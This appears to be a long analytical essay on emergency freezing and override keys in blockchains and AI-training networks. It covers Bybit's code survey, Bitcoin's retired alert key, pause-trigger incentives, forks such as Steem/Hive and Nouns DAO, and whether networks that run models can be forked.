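Most of the networks Bybit studied did not mention freezing powers in their public documentation, so Bybit's researchers searched the code. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, to look for a list of blocked addresses, a way for the network's computers to load that list, and a step that rejects transactions from those addresses. They developed its instructions on Sui's code, where they already knew the answer, and then reviewed its findings by hand. They concluded that 16 of the 166 blockchains could already freeze funds and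 that another 19 could do so after fairly small changes.

The 16 differ in how much an outsider can see.

| Where the blocklist is | Blockchains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| In the published software | 5, including BNB Chain and VeChain | Anyone |
| In configuration files on validators' machines | 10, including Sui and Aptos | Validators, the network's foundation and core developers |
| In a program on the ledger | 1, HECO | Anyone |

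Freezing addresses through a configuration file creates no public list of them. Outsiders may notice an address has stopped sending transactions, but they cannot look up the reason. On these ten blockchains, even users who know the power exists cannot check how validators use it unless somebody publishes a record.

The count is uncertain. Bybit reports that the AI model wrongly flagged the Symbol blockchain because of a feature that lets people refuse tokens sent to their own accounts. The researchers also missed freezing code in the Plume blockchain at first because they had searched only one of its two code repositories. Manually checking the positive results catches false positives like Symbol more reliably than missed cases like Plume, so the true number may be higher.

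A search for blocklists also misses other ways to intervene. Bybit listed Arbitrum among the 19 blockchains that would need changes, but five months later Arbitrum's Security Council moved stolen ether by briefly replacing a contract. Sonic was in the sample but in neither group, yet it froze an attacker's addresses in the month Bybit published, perhaps with a function added after the search. Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* quotes Armin Reiter of A31 Labs, who argues that any blockchain can add freezing and that what matters is whether its validators accept the change. The 166 blockchains in the sample did not include Bittensor.

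Bybit (2025) called the freezing functions "hidden" in the headline of its press release. VeChain objected that it had "never operated a 'hidden' fund freezing feature", according to The Cryptonomist's *Blockchain freezing revealed* (2025). VeChain told Protos that validators can reject transactions only after community governance enables the check, as it did after a theft in 2019, and that nobody can seize funds or freeze them unilaterally.

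VeChain was right to dispute the word "hidden", because its list of 469 blocked addresses is in public code and Bybit's own report describes this method as a "public blacklist". Its denial that it has a freezing power is less convincing. In December 2019 CryptoSlate quoted VeChain's announcement that blocking the addresses "froze about 727 million VETs" (VET is the network's token). The announcement also shows that VeChain's validators, called Authority Masternodes, had blocked the addresses before the wider vote of token holders. The community therefore authorised the freeze in advance only if the masternodes' own vote counts as the community's; otherwise it only endorsed the freeze afterwards. The label "can freeze funds" leaves out who can add an address and whether a vote has to come first, and users need to know both.

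### Disclosing the holders, powers, conditions and uses

Users can recognise misuse much more easily if they know the rules in advance. Elem and Talmon recommend that networks publish their criteria for intervening before any incident, with a threshold for each and a score that combines them. Their list draws on factors that Friederike Ernst, a co-founder of Gnosis, named in January 2026. The list includes the type and novelty of the attack, the share of the network's money at risk, and whether the affected application had promised that nobody could change it.

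The lending service Liqwid disclosed its emergency power in advance. In March 2024 a public proposal gave its core team a "kill switch" that needs one signature and can halt the market within 5 to 15 minutes if price data fail. Liqwid paused a market in October 2025, and the 20 posts that Elem and Talmon scored averaged a mildly favourable +0.204. This is very little evidence, but it is consistent with users tolerating a power they already know about.

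The strongest objection to full disclosure is that named signers become targets. The thieves who stole from Drift had to find members of its Security Council before they could deceive them. A network can reduce this risk by publishing the signers' roles and how many must sign, but not their names. Tarn could say that its three signers work for a founder's company, a security company and a university laboratory, each in a different country. An outside auditor could confirm this in private. Each signer would have a separate public key, so users could see which of the three had approved an action.

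But users would then have to trust the auditor. Tarn's key is much easier to steal if its signers share an employer, and users cannot check whether they do without knowing something about them. Secrecy may also hurt users more than it hurts serious attackers, who can spend months working out who the signers are. Anonymous signers are therefore easier to justify for a key that can only pause the network than for one with root access.

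Published conditions can also help attackers avoid an alarm or set it off deliberately. If Tarn pauses whenever more than 1 per cent of all credits leave in an hour, a thief can take 0.9 per cent an hour and have more than a fifth of them after a day. Somebody who wants to disrupt Tarn can move enough credits to cause a pause. Rules about AI work have the same problem. One of Bittensor's grounds for cutting off a subnet was that its owner had no plan to bring miners back. An owner could get around that rule by writing a plan.

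Tarn could publish the standard that its keyholders must apply, such as evidence of theft or of tampering with the official model, and keep the exact alarm settings secret. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because an alarm setting is a small secret that its holders can easily change. But this arrangement leaves the keyholders more discretion. Elem and Talmon describe a similar disagreement in constitutional theory about whether a fixed threshold can identify an emergency or whether some institution must have the authority to declare one.

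A third objection is that **a visible key invites legal demands**. The restraining notice that Gerstein served for North Korea's creditors identified the address where Arbitrum's council had put the Kelp DAO ether. Under the New York rule quoted in it, the notice binds third parties only if they owe the debtor money or hold property in which the debtor has an interest. Holding the ether therefore exposed the council to this claim more than any description of its powers did, and everyone could see the transfer on the ledger. Keeping the signers anonymous would not have prevented the claim, because the lawyers could also serve the notice on large token holders.

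Secrecy might do more than disclosure to prevent a court order like the one that made Oasis use its access to recover stolen funds, since claimants are unlikely to ask a court to order the use of a power they have never heard of. That protection would probably end when the key was first used. If a court asked the keyholders about their powers, they would also have to reveal them or risk punishment. Limiting what the key can do is safer, because a court cannot make the holders use a power they do not have.

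Some information should be public only after a delay. If the keyholders act because they have found a fault, an immediate explanation could help attackers exploit it. Tarn could announce the action at once and publish the reasons within seven days of the repair. In the meantime, it could put a fingerprint of the sealed report on the ledger so that users could later check that nobody had rewritten it. Without a deadline, the keyholders could postpone publication indefinitely.

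### Bitcoin's alert key

Bitcoin had a key whose existence was public from the start, although some of its holders were secret. Its developers eventually published the key itself. In August 2010 somebody exploited a fault to create a huge number of counterfeit bitcoins. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Alert system*, Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, then hastily added a way to warn users. Satoshi described it on a public forum, in *Development of alert system*, before releasing it.

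At first, only Satoshi had the private key. An alert signed with it spread from computer to computer and put a warning on users' screens. In early versions, an alert also made six commands return an error, including those for sending bitcoins and checking a balance. Satoshi wanted automated websites to stop trading until their owners had looked into the problem.

Users on the forum quickly raised most of the objections that people now make to override keys. One asked whether a government could arrest Satoshi, take the key and shut down the network. Another refused to run software that one person could turn off. Satoshi answered that the key could at most disable the six commands temporarily. Several users wanted the function off by default. Satoshi left it on but added a switch to disable it.

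People who read the forum could therefore object, or opt out, before the key had sent an alert. But one user pointed out that many others would install the new version without realising it contained a remote control. Announcing a key on a forum for enthusiasts is better than saying nothing, but it does not obtain every user's consent.

The key's holders were harder to keep track of. Satoshi had passed it to the developer Gavin Andresen by September 2011, according to an email on the developers' mailing list, and other people later received copies. *Alert System Retirement* (2016), the official notice of its withdrawal, explains that nobody could take the key back from developers who had left. Because every holder had the same key, nobody could tell which of them had sent an alert.

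*Completing the retirement of the alert system* (Andrew C, 2016) quotes in full a plan by Gregory Maxwell, another developer, to end the system. Maxwell had "good reason to believe" that the key had leaked. A developer had given it to Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange that attackers later broke into, and the Japanese police had taken equipment belonging to its chief executive. Maxwell worried that somebody could send a false alert and make another keyholder look responsible. People had also started to mistake the key for a way of governing Bitcoin. One developer had wanted to use it to control fees, and a Bloq employee had wanted developers to use it to remotely change the mining difficulty.

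A multisig would have avoided some of these problems, because each holder has a separate key that the others can replace. The Bitcoin developers decided to retire the system instead. On 19 January 2017 they broadcast a final alert, which older software treated as overriding every other alert because it had the highest possible identification number. The final alert displayed a fixed warning that the key was compromised. Version 0.14 of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, included the same message in March and sent it to vulnerable older machines.

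The developers planned to publish the private key next, but *Alert System Retirement* records that they postponed this on 1 May 2017 because attackers might use the key against older software. Bishop (2018) published it on 2 July 2018 in *Alert key disclosure*. If everybody could sign an alert, a signature would no longer prove anything, so nobody could use an old copy of the key to pose as an authority. CoinDesk's *What Happened When a Secret Bitcoin Key Went Public* adds that the key was published partly because of secrecy about who originally held it.

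The delay gave the developers time to deal with serious faults. While preparing to publish the key, they found that the software did not limit how many alerts a computer would store. A keyholder could send alerts until the computer ran out of memory and crashed, a far worse effect than the six disabled commands Satoshi had described. An attacker could also cancel the final alert, because the software checked whether a new alert cancelled older ones before it checked whether the final alert blocked the new one. By July 2018, fewer than 4 per cent of Bitcoin's computers were still vulnerable.

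The alert key's history supports publishing an override's code and paying people to examine it before launch. The alert code had been open for years, but developers found many of its faults only when they knew everyone was about to get the key. That history also supports delaying some disclosures, since publishing on schedule in 2017 would have put more computers at risk.

The alert key is weaker evidence about keys with greater powers. It could not reverse a transaction, move anyone's bitcoins or change the network's rules, and by the time it was retired, users could easily get warnings elsewhere. Publishing the private key was fairly safe only because most computers no longer accepted alerts signed with it. If Tarn published its root keys while its validators still accepted them, the first thief to use them could take control of the whole network.

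### Letting anyone trigger a pause

A network can open its emergency power more safely by limiting both the action and the conditions for using it. Software can check those conditions automatically. Elem and Talmon describe the Credible Layer, a system made by the company Phylax, in which applications publish rules about what should never happen. Before the network processes a transaction, the operator's computer simulates it and discards it if it would break a rule. The blockchain Linea adopted the system in January 2026. Elem and Talmon write that it produces no false positives "by construction", but this is true only of the rule as written, and a badly written rule would still block honest transactions.

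Automatic rules work best for conditions that a computer can check, such as a limit on an agent's daily spending. They are less useful when someone has to judge the evidence, for example when an AI model starts behaving strangely. A network could instead let anyone call a pause by locking up a deposit. If a later review finds a real attack, the caller gets the deposit back with a reward; otherwise, the network keeps it. No signer has to be available, and criminals have no fixed group to bribe or threaten. But somebody could call a pause maliciously, a risk that contributed to the lending service MakerDAO's decision to abandon its shutdown module.

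The deposit and reward together determine how sure a caller needs to be. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, *D* the deposit and *R* the reward, calling a pause pays on average when:

*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which means *p* > *D* / (*D* + *R*)

Tarn can compare this with its own interests. In the earlier example, an attack drained $200,000 a minute, a council took 75 minutes to stop it, and a pause cost bystanders $5 million. A caller who acted after ten minutes would save $13 million. The council would have paused the network anyway, so a correct alarm adds no disruption, while a false one costs $5 million. An early pause is therefore worth the risk to Tarn if *p* × 13 > (1 − *p*) × 5, which means *p* must be above about 28 per cent.

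| Deposit | Reward | How likely an attack must be before calling pays | Share of a false alarm's cost that the deposit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1.3m | 28% | 10% |
| $5m | $1.3m | 79% | 100% |
| $5m | $13m | 28% | 100% |

The first arrangement gives honest callers the right incentive, but its deposit is too small to deter malicious ones. Somebody who expected to make $2 million by betting on a fall in the price of credits would accept losing $500,000 to cause a pause. A $5 million deposit would deter that person, but with a $1.3 million reward, honest callers would stay silent until they were nearly 80 per cent sure. Raising the reward to $13 million would fix this, but it would give the caller everything the alarm saved. Few people who notice an attack would have $5 million available for the deposit anyway.

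Tarn could ease this conflict by making false alarms less harmful. If a public trigger closed only one market and cost bystanders $500,000, a $500,000 deposit would cover the damage. Several people could pool their money to pay it. If the required deposit doubled after each false alarm in the same month, four in a row would cost $7.5 million in total. Rewards should come only from money that the pause demonstrably saved, because otherwise somebody could stage an attack on their own accounts and collect $1.3 million for reporting it.

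Reviewers still have to decide which alarms were false, and their mistakes affect the price too. If they wrongly rejected one real alarm in five, a caller with the $500,000 deposit would need to be about 35 per cent sure that the alarm was real, instead of 28. On an AI network, reviewers can check counterfeit credits against the ledger fairly quickly, but they may need weeks of testing to tell whether someone has tampered with a model. The caller's deposit would stay locked meanwhile, so Tarn would have to pay a larger reward for reporting a suspicious model than for reporting a theft.

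## How does the right to fork restrain whoever holds the key?

Publishing a key's rules helps users notice when the keyholders break them, but it gives users no way to respond. On most blockchains, users can respond by copying the network without the key and carrying on without the keyholders. This right to fork could restrain keyholders even if nobody uses it, because an abuse might drive away the users who make the keyholders' tokens valuable. How strongly it restrains them depends on what they own, what they could gain from abusing the key and how many users would move.

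Suppose Tarn's keyholders use their root access to seize the balances of a hundred critics in block 500. The signed instruction is in the ledger, so everyone can see it. The critics and their supporters take Tarn's published code and the state at block 499, before the seizure. They delete the override key from that state, remove the code that accepts it, and probably delete the keyholders' credits too.

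Then they need validators. If two of Tarn's five validators join them, neither side has the four votes it needs for a new block, so both have to restart by hand with a new list of validators. Finally, customers, agents, merchants and exchanges decide which network to use, and the prices of the two currencies show which one traders expect to last.

### Exit, voice and forking

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses to a declining organisation. Unhappy members can leave (exit), or they can complain, protest or vote (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, and loyalty keeps people around long enough to complain. But easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman's example was state schools that lose their most demanding parents to private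 ones.

Berg and Berg (2020), in *Exit, voice, and forking*, add forking as a third response, in which a group secedes with a copy of the existing institutions. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor was an ordinary exit, because the company left the ledger behind. A fork copies the balances and history, so people give up less by leaving.

The ability to leave matters most where users have little say. Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, observe that online communities give people many ways to express themselves but rarely give average users direct control over policy. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, makes a similar argument about AI companies. She wants users to be able to move the context they have built up with one provider to another, as they can move a phone number, because "a person who can leave is a citizen".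 When Anthropic disabled two new models for every customer in 2026 to comply with a US government order, Blockchain Commons responded that without the ability to walk away, "consent collapses into coercion", and urged people to own their models, hardware and keys. Unlike customers of a closed AI service, users of an open network have something they can copy.

Forking began in open-source software, whose licences let anyone copy, change and republish a program. Programmers have often disapproved of it. Berg and Berg cite a source that calls forking the "cardinal sin" of open source because it duplicates work and divides developers. They also cite research suggesting that it protects projects from opportunists.

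Forks over governance seem to be rare in small projects and common in large ones. In a study of 566 forked programs that Berg and Berg cite, only 4 of the 381 identifiable reasons for forking were community disagreements or breaches of trust. In a second study, of 26 larger and more mature projects, 46 per cent of forks arose from governance problems or cultural differences. Neither figure measures how well the threat of a fork works, because no fork occurs when the threat succeeds.

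The best-documented case of a successful threat is Segwit2x, a plan to let Bitcoin process more transactions by making its blocks larger. Arruñada and Garicano (2018), in *Blockchain*, report that its promoters abandoned it in November 2017 because they feared a split. They had learned from prices in a new futures market, among other signals, that the community did not agree. This supports the claim in *Blockchain networks as constitutional and competitive polycentric orders* that the rules of such networks evolve in response to users' threat to leave.

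But Segwit2x was an upgrade that many people wanted, and nobody was abusing a key. Arruñada and Garicano show that when members can always refuse a change, a decentralised network tends to adopt only changes that benefit everyone. The right to fork therefore hinders some useful changes as well as harmful ones. It could also make keyholders hesitate to carry out a justified rescue that a large minority opposes.

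### When abuse stops paying

Suppose Tarn is worth $2 billion and its keyholders own $200 million of its credits. They could gain $150 million in dollars by abusing the key. If users respond with a fork that takes half of Tarn's value, and the fork's founders delete the keyholders' credits from the copy, the keyholders lose $100 million. They still come out $50 million ahead. Abuse stops paying when:

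share of value lost × keyholders' stake > gain from abuse

In this case the share has to exceed 150/200, or 75 per cent. Bittensor's token fell by 22 per cent when Covenant AI left, and a fall of that size would cost Tarn's keyholders only $44 million.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Keyholders' result if half the value leaves | Loss of value needed to deter them |
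|---|---|---|
| None | Gain $50m | 75% |
| They own $400m of credits | Lose $50m | 37.5% |
| They own $20m of credits | Gain $140m | No loss is large enough |
| They take the $150m in credits and cannot sell before the fork | Lose $25m | About 43% |
| They have bet on a lower price and earn $1m for each 1% fall | Gain $100m | No loss is large enough |
| The chance of a fork is only 50% | Gain $100m on average | No loss is large enough |
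| The fork copies their credits, and the two networks together keep Tarn's value | Gain $150m | No loss is large enough |

The threat of a fork is a much better deterrent when keyholders have a large stake in the network and any gain from misusing the key would be in its own currency. It does not deter anyone who would gain in some other way. A thief who steals the key has no stake to lose, and neither does a court that compels the keyholders to use it. Honest keyholders can also become harder to deter if they gradually sell their tokens, so it helps if they have to lock some up for as long as they hold the key. Future income works as a stake too. Arruñada and Garicano make this point about Apple, which has a reason to treat app developers fairly because it hopes to profit from them for many years.

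On networks where tokens carry votes, a large stake also gives keyholders more power over the ordinary rules. This is a drawback because they might then be able to get what they want without using the key.

A plain copy of the ledger gives every holder the same balance on both networks, keyholders included. If the original and the fork are each worth $1 billion, keyholders with a 10% share own $100 million on each and have lost nothing. To punish the keyholders, the dissenters have to remove the keyholders' balances from the copy, which is the kind of override the dissenters are complaining about.

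### Who moves first?

The model takes the size of the fork as given, but each user's decision depends on what the others do. A market for AI work, unlike a program on one person's computer, is useful only if other people use it too. In Arruñada and Garicano's model, these network effects can produce three stable outcomes: everybody accepts a change, everybody rejects it, or the network splits. Which one occurs depends largely on what people expect.

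The same reasoning applies to an abuse on Tarn. Suppose Tarn is worth $100 a year to each user when everybody uses it and proportionally less when fewer do. The abuse costs everyone who stays $30 a year, and moving costs the equivalent of $10 a year. If *s* is the share of users who leave, leaving is better when:

100 × *s* − 10 > 100 × (1 − *s*) − 30

So *s* must be above 40 per cent. If users expect 35 per cent to leave, each does better by staying, and the fork fails. Yet if they all moved, each would get $90 a year instead of $70.

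If moving costs $25, the tipping point rises to 47.5 per cent. If it costs more than $30, users are better off putting up with the abuse even if they could all leave together. Keyholders can therefore avoid a fork by taking a little less from each user than moving would cost them. Dissenters can improve their chances by keeping tested software ready and agreeing in advance which copy they would support. These steps lower the cost of moving and make it easier to predict what others will do.

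### Ethereum and Ethereum Classic

In 2016 Ethereum's fork was itself the override, and the dissenters were the people who refused to take part. The fork reversed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that had raised up to $250 million from thousands of backers. According to Arruñada and Garicano, critics accused the Ethereum team of a conflict of interest and of treating transactions as final only when it suited them. A kinder interpretation is that the team broke a rule once to protect the whole community. The team had no key that could force the change through. It published new software, and miners (the operators who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time) chose whether to install it.

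Ethereum Classic, the dissenters' network, preserved the original history, including the theft. Anyone who held ether outside The DAO before the split now had that amount on both networks. The dissenters therefore kept the rules they had signed up to without having to give up their ether on the new chain.

Ten months later, Ethereum Classic's market value was 4.88 per cent of Ethereum's. Ethereum Classic's price had risen about 13-fold and Ethereum's more than 24-fold. Arruñada and Garicano cautiously treat the gap as a sign that the market approved of the rescue, because the original dispute was still the main difference between the two coins. They also note that only a few exchanges traded Ethereum Classic, which would have held down its price whatever traders thought of the rescue.

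Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin offers another explanation in an essay republished by ChainCatcher, though he was a party to the dispute. The two networks were technically almost identical, but only one attracted large resources. He attributes this to legitimacy, a social force that is not part of the code.

A split of this size is a very weak deterrent. Ethereum Classic had less than 5 per cent of the two networks' combined value. Losing the same share would cost Tarn's keyholders about $9 million, against a gain of $150 million.

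A fork can protect dissenters quite well without punishing the people they leave. Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in August 2017 over the size of blocks, and was worth around 10 per cent of Bitcoin over the next two months. The split did not reduce their combined value at the time, although people had feared it would. The minority got the network they wanted, and the majority lost little or nothing.

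### Steem and Hive

The struggle over Steem in 2020 is closer to the case of an abusive keyholder, although the two sides disagreed about who was abusing their power. Steem is a social media blockchain whose best-known site is Steemit. Its users elect validators, called witnesses, with votes in proportion to the tokens they have staked. Whoever controls enough tokens can choose the witnesses, who can change the rules, so nobody needs a separate override key.

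Steemit Inc. had mined a large holding of tokens when the network began and had promised to spend them on development and not to vote with them. In February 2020 Tron, a blockchain company led by Justin Sun, bought Steemit Inc., and the witnesses worried that Tron would not keep this promise. In their *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, they announced new software that rejected twelve kinds of operation, including votes and transfers, from five of Steemit Inc.'s accounts.

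The witnesses described the freeze as temporary but gave no end date. When a user asked about a sunset clause, another replied that voters could always replace the witnesses. A third objected that blocking transfers had been unnecessary, because withdrawing staked tokens took 13 weeks and the community would have had time to react. One witness in the top 20 supported the aim but declined to run the software.

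New votes did replace the witnesses within days. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that three cryptocurrency exchanges staked more than 42 million tokens on 2 March. With their support, Steemit's team voted out all 20 leading witnesses, installed its own and lifted the freeze, which the team called "criminal and illegal".

The defeated side launched a copy called Hive on 20 March. According to *Announcing the Launch of Hive Blockchain*, users could log in with their existing keys and find their old posts and matching balances. More than 30 developers were working on it. To stop exchanges from swinging another election, Hive made newly staked tokens wait 30 days before they could vote on witnesses or funding.

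Hive gave no tokens to the accounts that held Steemit Inc.'s original stake, or to people who had "actively contributed to (and publicly declared support for)" the centralisation of Steem. Several users asked for a list of the excluded accounts, and one later complained that nobody had answered. Others said Hive was punishing people for their opinions. A fork has deterrent force because it can remove a stake like Steemit Inc.'s, but Hive's founders used the same power against people who had merely taken the other side.

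Steem's new witnesses retaliated by freezing eight accounts with 17.6 million tokens in early April, according to *Steem Witnesses Freeze $3.2M in Latest Tit-for-Tat With Hard Fork Insurgents* (2020). On 20 May they used a hard fork to seize 23.6 million tokens, worth about $6.3 million, from 64 accounts, according to CoinDesk (2020). A Steemit post accused the owners of "criminal activities" against the network. The witnesses said in an accompanying *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* that users could propose exempting particular accounts. The dissenters had kept their tokens on Hive, but some lost their tokens on Steem. Fear of such a seizure could easily discourage people from leading a fork.

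Because both ledgers are public and accounts kept their names, researchers could track who moved. *Analyzing User Migration in Blockchain Online Social Networks* (Ba, Dileo and colleagues, 2025) compared users' activity before and after the split, up to January 2021. It counted anyone active on Hive as having moved, and anyone active only on Steem as having stayed.

| Type of activity | Moved to Hive | Stayed on Steem | Share of active users who moved |
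|---|---|---|---|
| Social, such as posts and votes | 21,454 | 43,339 | 33% |
| Monetary, such as transfers | 16,295 | 12,757 | 56% |

These shares overstate how many people abandoned Steem, because someone who tried Hive once and went back to Steem counts as having moved. They also leave out more than 1.2 million accounts in each category that were inactive on both networks.

Social ties seem to have kept people from leaving. Close-knit groups whose members sent each other money were more likely to stay than loosely connected groups on the edge of the network. This fits the idea that people move when they expect their contacts to move. This is only a correlation, though, and close-knit groups may have stayed for some other reason their members shared.

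*User migration across Web3 online social networks*, by Galdeman, Zignani and Gaito, uses a stricter definition, counting users as having moved only if at least three-quarters of their latest activity was on Hive. Measured by social activity, 52.4 per cent of the 21 most established witnesses had moved, while 54.8 per cent of all active users had stayed on Steem. People who had interacted with those witnesses were 11.7 percentage points more likely to move than active users in general. A fork therefore depends heavily on whether a few prominent people lead it.

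Steemit's team held an enormous stake, but the possibility of a fork did not stop it from taking control. Sun may have underestimated the dissenters, or may have valued control more than the tokens. Of Steem's monetary users, 56 per cent moved to Hive. If Tarn lost the same share of its value, its keyholders would lose $112 million and still profit by $38 million. This comparison is rough, because a network's value need not fall in proportion to its users. Hive did give tens of thousands of people another network to use, where the disputed stake had no power over them.

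### Nouns DAO

Nouns DAO, an organisation on Ethereum, lets members who fork take money with them. It has auctioned one digital collectible, called a Noun, every day since 2021 and put the proceeds into a shared treasury. Each Noun carries one vote on how to spend the treasury, so a majority could vote to pay the money to itself. The project's foundation could veto such a proposal, but that would protect the minority only if the foundation chose to do it.

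In 2023 members added a fork right to the organisation's code. To leave, members deposit their Nouns in a contract. If they deposit at least 20 per cent of all Nouns, a fork begins, and others have a week to join. The old organisation cannot carry out proposals during that week, so a majority cannot empty the treasury while people are leaving. The contract then creates a new organisation and sends it the leavers' proportional share of the treasury. Members of the new organisation can stay in it or withdraw their share.

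The Nouns fork mechanism removes most of the difficulty of coordinating an exit. Once a fork has begun, members who leave get the same amount per Noun however many others follow, and they do not need an exchange to list a new currency. They can also leave before a harmful proposal takes effect, and so avoid the loss it would cause.

The first fork came in September 2023. Holders of about 56 per cent of the Nouns joined it and took roughly $27 million. Some were long-standing members who disliked how the organisation spent its money, and others were traders who had noticed that a Noun cost less on the market than its share of the treasury was worth.

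Suppose a treasury holds 10,000 ether and there are 500 tokens, so each token's share is 20 ether. If the market price is 15 ether, a trader with no complaint about the majority can buy a token, join a fork and withdraw 20, a profit of one-third. Such buying pushes the price up towards 20 ether, which helps dissatisfied members who want to sell. But it also takes money from the projects that the remaining members wanted to fund, and in this case they were left with less than half of the treasury.

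The design would be hard to apply to Tarn. Each Noun is backed by a treasury that a contract can divide, but most of the value of Tarn's credits comes from people's willingness to use them. Tarn could give leavers only a share of any reserve it held. A 20 per cent threshold also leaves smaller minorities unprotected, but a much lower one would let traders start a fork whenever the market price fell below the treasury's value.

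### What a copy leaves behind

The common claim that users "can always fork" can mean three different things. **Legal permission** is the easiest to get. Many other currencies, for instance, have reused Bitcoin's software under its open licence. But a licence to copy code does not usually include the right to use the project's name, which the keyholders or their foundation may own as a trademark.

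**Technical ability** to fork requires a complete copy of the state, enough computers to run it and people who can maintain the software. Hive had all three because the dissenters included experienced developers and former witnesses. If Tarn's users could download the code but only its five validators kept the full state, the users would be allowed to fork but unable to do so.

A fork's chance of survival depends on other people. According to a CoinDesk essay on blockchain governance, forking a blockchain is easier than forking a nation state but still requires enough users and miners. Exchanges list only a small fraction of the thousands of cryptocurrencies, so a fork with few users may not get listed. Without a listing, its currency is harder to sell, which drives away the users it has.

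Outside issuers can have even more influence. Suppose Tarn's accounts hold $300 million in stablecoins. After a fork, each ledger shows $300 million in coins, but the issuer still has only $300 million to back them. It will redeem the coins on one network, and those on the other become worthless. Businesses that depend on stablecoins have to follow the issuer, whatever they think of the keyholders. The same applies to any promise from outside the network, such as a company's agreement to accept credits as payment or a bridge's claim on tokens held elsewhere.

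Forks also tend to favour the wealthy and well informed. Small holders may not hear about a dispute until the exchanges have chosen a side, while large holders can hire developers and negotiate with exchanges. On Steem, people who used the network for money moved to Hive more often than those who only posted. If the most capable critics leave, those who remain have less chance of restraining the keyholders by voting, a problem similar to the one Hirschman worried about in schools. Automatic copying reduces the unfairness somewhat, since Hive's users did not have to claim their new tokens and could start using them months later. But people who kept their tokens on an exchange had to rely on it to pass on the new ones.

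Finally, a fork comes after the harm. Hive launched 18 days after Steemit's team replaced the witnesses, which was fast for a new network, but the thieves who misused Drift's override needed about 12 minutes. Copying the ledger from before such a theft would restore everyone's balances on paper, but the real assets would already be on other blockchains. Ethereum's fork could reverse the theft from The DAO only because the fund's rules kept the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks.

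## Can a network that runs AI be forked, and should it be?

Users who fork a currency need its ledger, its code and enough people to follow them. Users who fork an AI network also need its model, which may have cost more to make than the rest of the network combined. Whether they can take the model depends mainly on whether anyone outside the keyholders' control has a complete copy of the weights. Such a copy lets users leave an abusive network with most of what they valued, but it also lets other people keep running a model that the keyholders had good reason to stop. Without one, a shutdown is more likely to work, whether or not it is justified.

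### What a fork has to carry

| Part of the network | Can people copy it? | Main cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Yes, if they can get the full state | Storage, and people to run it | Validators who keep the state to themselves |
| Code | Yes, if its licence allows | Maintenance | The owner of any unpublished parts |
| Model weights | Yes, if anyone will share a complete copy | Hours of downloading | Whoever holds the only copy; after publication, nobody |
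| Training data | Public text, yes; private data, usually not | Storage and preparation | The owners of private data |
| Reputation records | Yes, if they are public | Very little | An operator who keeps them private |
| Computing power | No | Buying or renting processors | Processors' owners, cloud companies and governments |
| Contributors | No | Pay and persuasion | The contributors themselves |

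Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training the model. Covenant AI's Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill about 144 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in just over three hours. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Covenant-72B* that each participant trained a complete copy, so all of them had the model before the company published it. The company also released versions saved during training, so developers of a fork who distrusted the final model could go back to an earlier one.

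With a copy of the weights, a fork can run and adjust a model, but it may not be able to train the next one. Pluralis Research, a company that promotes an alternative, points out that outsiders cannot copy the training code or see the dataset behind Meta's LLaMA models. Marin, an open project, publishes much more, and Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, links to a public record of the architecture, data and predicted results of its latest model. Private data is harder for a fork to obtain. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that decentralised training could attract data that people will not give to an AI company, such as conversations or car records, because the data can stay with its owner. A fork would have to ask every owner again for permission to train on it.

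A fork can copy contributors' reputation records, but it can't make the contributors move to the new network. During the Covenant-72B run, a validator measured how much contributors' updates improved the model and kept a running ranking. If a fork copied that ranking, the entries for people who stayed on the original network would be useless.

A fork has to attract both people and processors. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that contributors' machines joined a 40-day training run 669 times and left it 607 times. People who come and go this easily might try a fork, but the fork would have to keep recruiting. Most contributors to that run used consumer graphics processors. Participants in the training of Covenant-72B were each expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors, which means far fewer people could help a fork continue that model's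 training.

### The price of a replacement model

Users who cannot take the weights have to train a new model or adapt someone else's. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter in use for every token (a word or part of one) in the training text.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations | Who had the whole model during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Every participant |
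| Covenant-72B, published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Every participant |
| Pluralis-8B, May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | No contributor |
| Marin, begun August 2026 | 535 billion, with 23 billion in use at a time | 18 trillion planned | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Its developers |

Marin's run is the only one of the four that a single organisation conducted. The network that trained Pluralis-8B handled about 170,000 tokens a second. At the same computing speed, it would need roughly nine years to repeat Marin's run.

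Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading companies' models. The computing used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, against five-fold at the frontier, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thought this unlikely before 2030. Covenant-72B, which appeared later, used no more computing than the upper end of the range Epoch AI had given for decentralised runs.

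A fork can save most of this cost by starting from a free model. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model built on Seed-OSS, another developer's 36-billion-parameter model. Nous did all the later training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, on its decentralised network, Psyche. Users who had to leave their network's model behind might therefore lose only its advantage over the best model that anyone can download.

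### Models that no contributor holds

Pluralis wants to stop participants from leaving with the model, mainly for commercial reasons. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will not pay for very large training runs unless they can earn the money back. If any participant could copy the finished model and run it privately, the network could not charge for access. Pluralis therefore proposes a protocol model, which works only inside its network.

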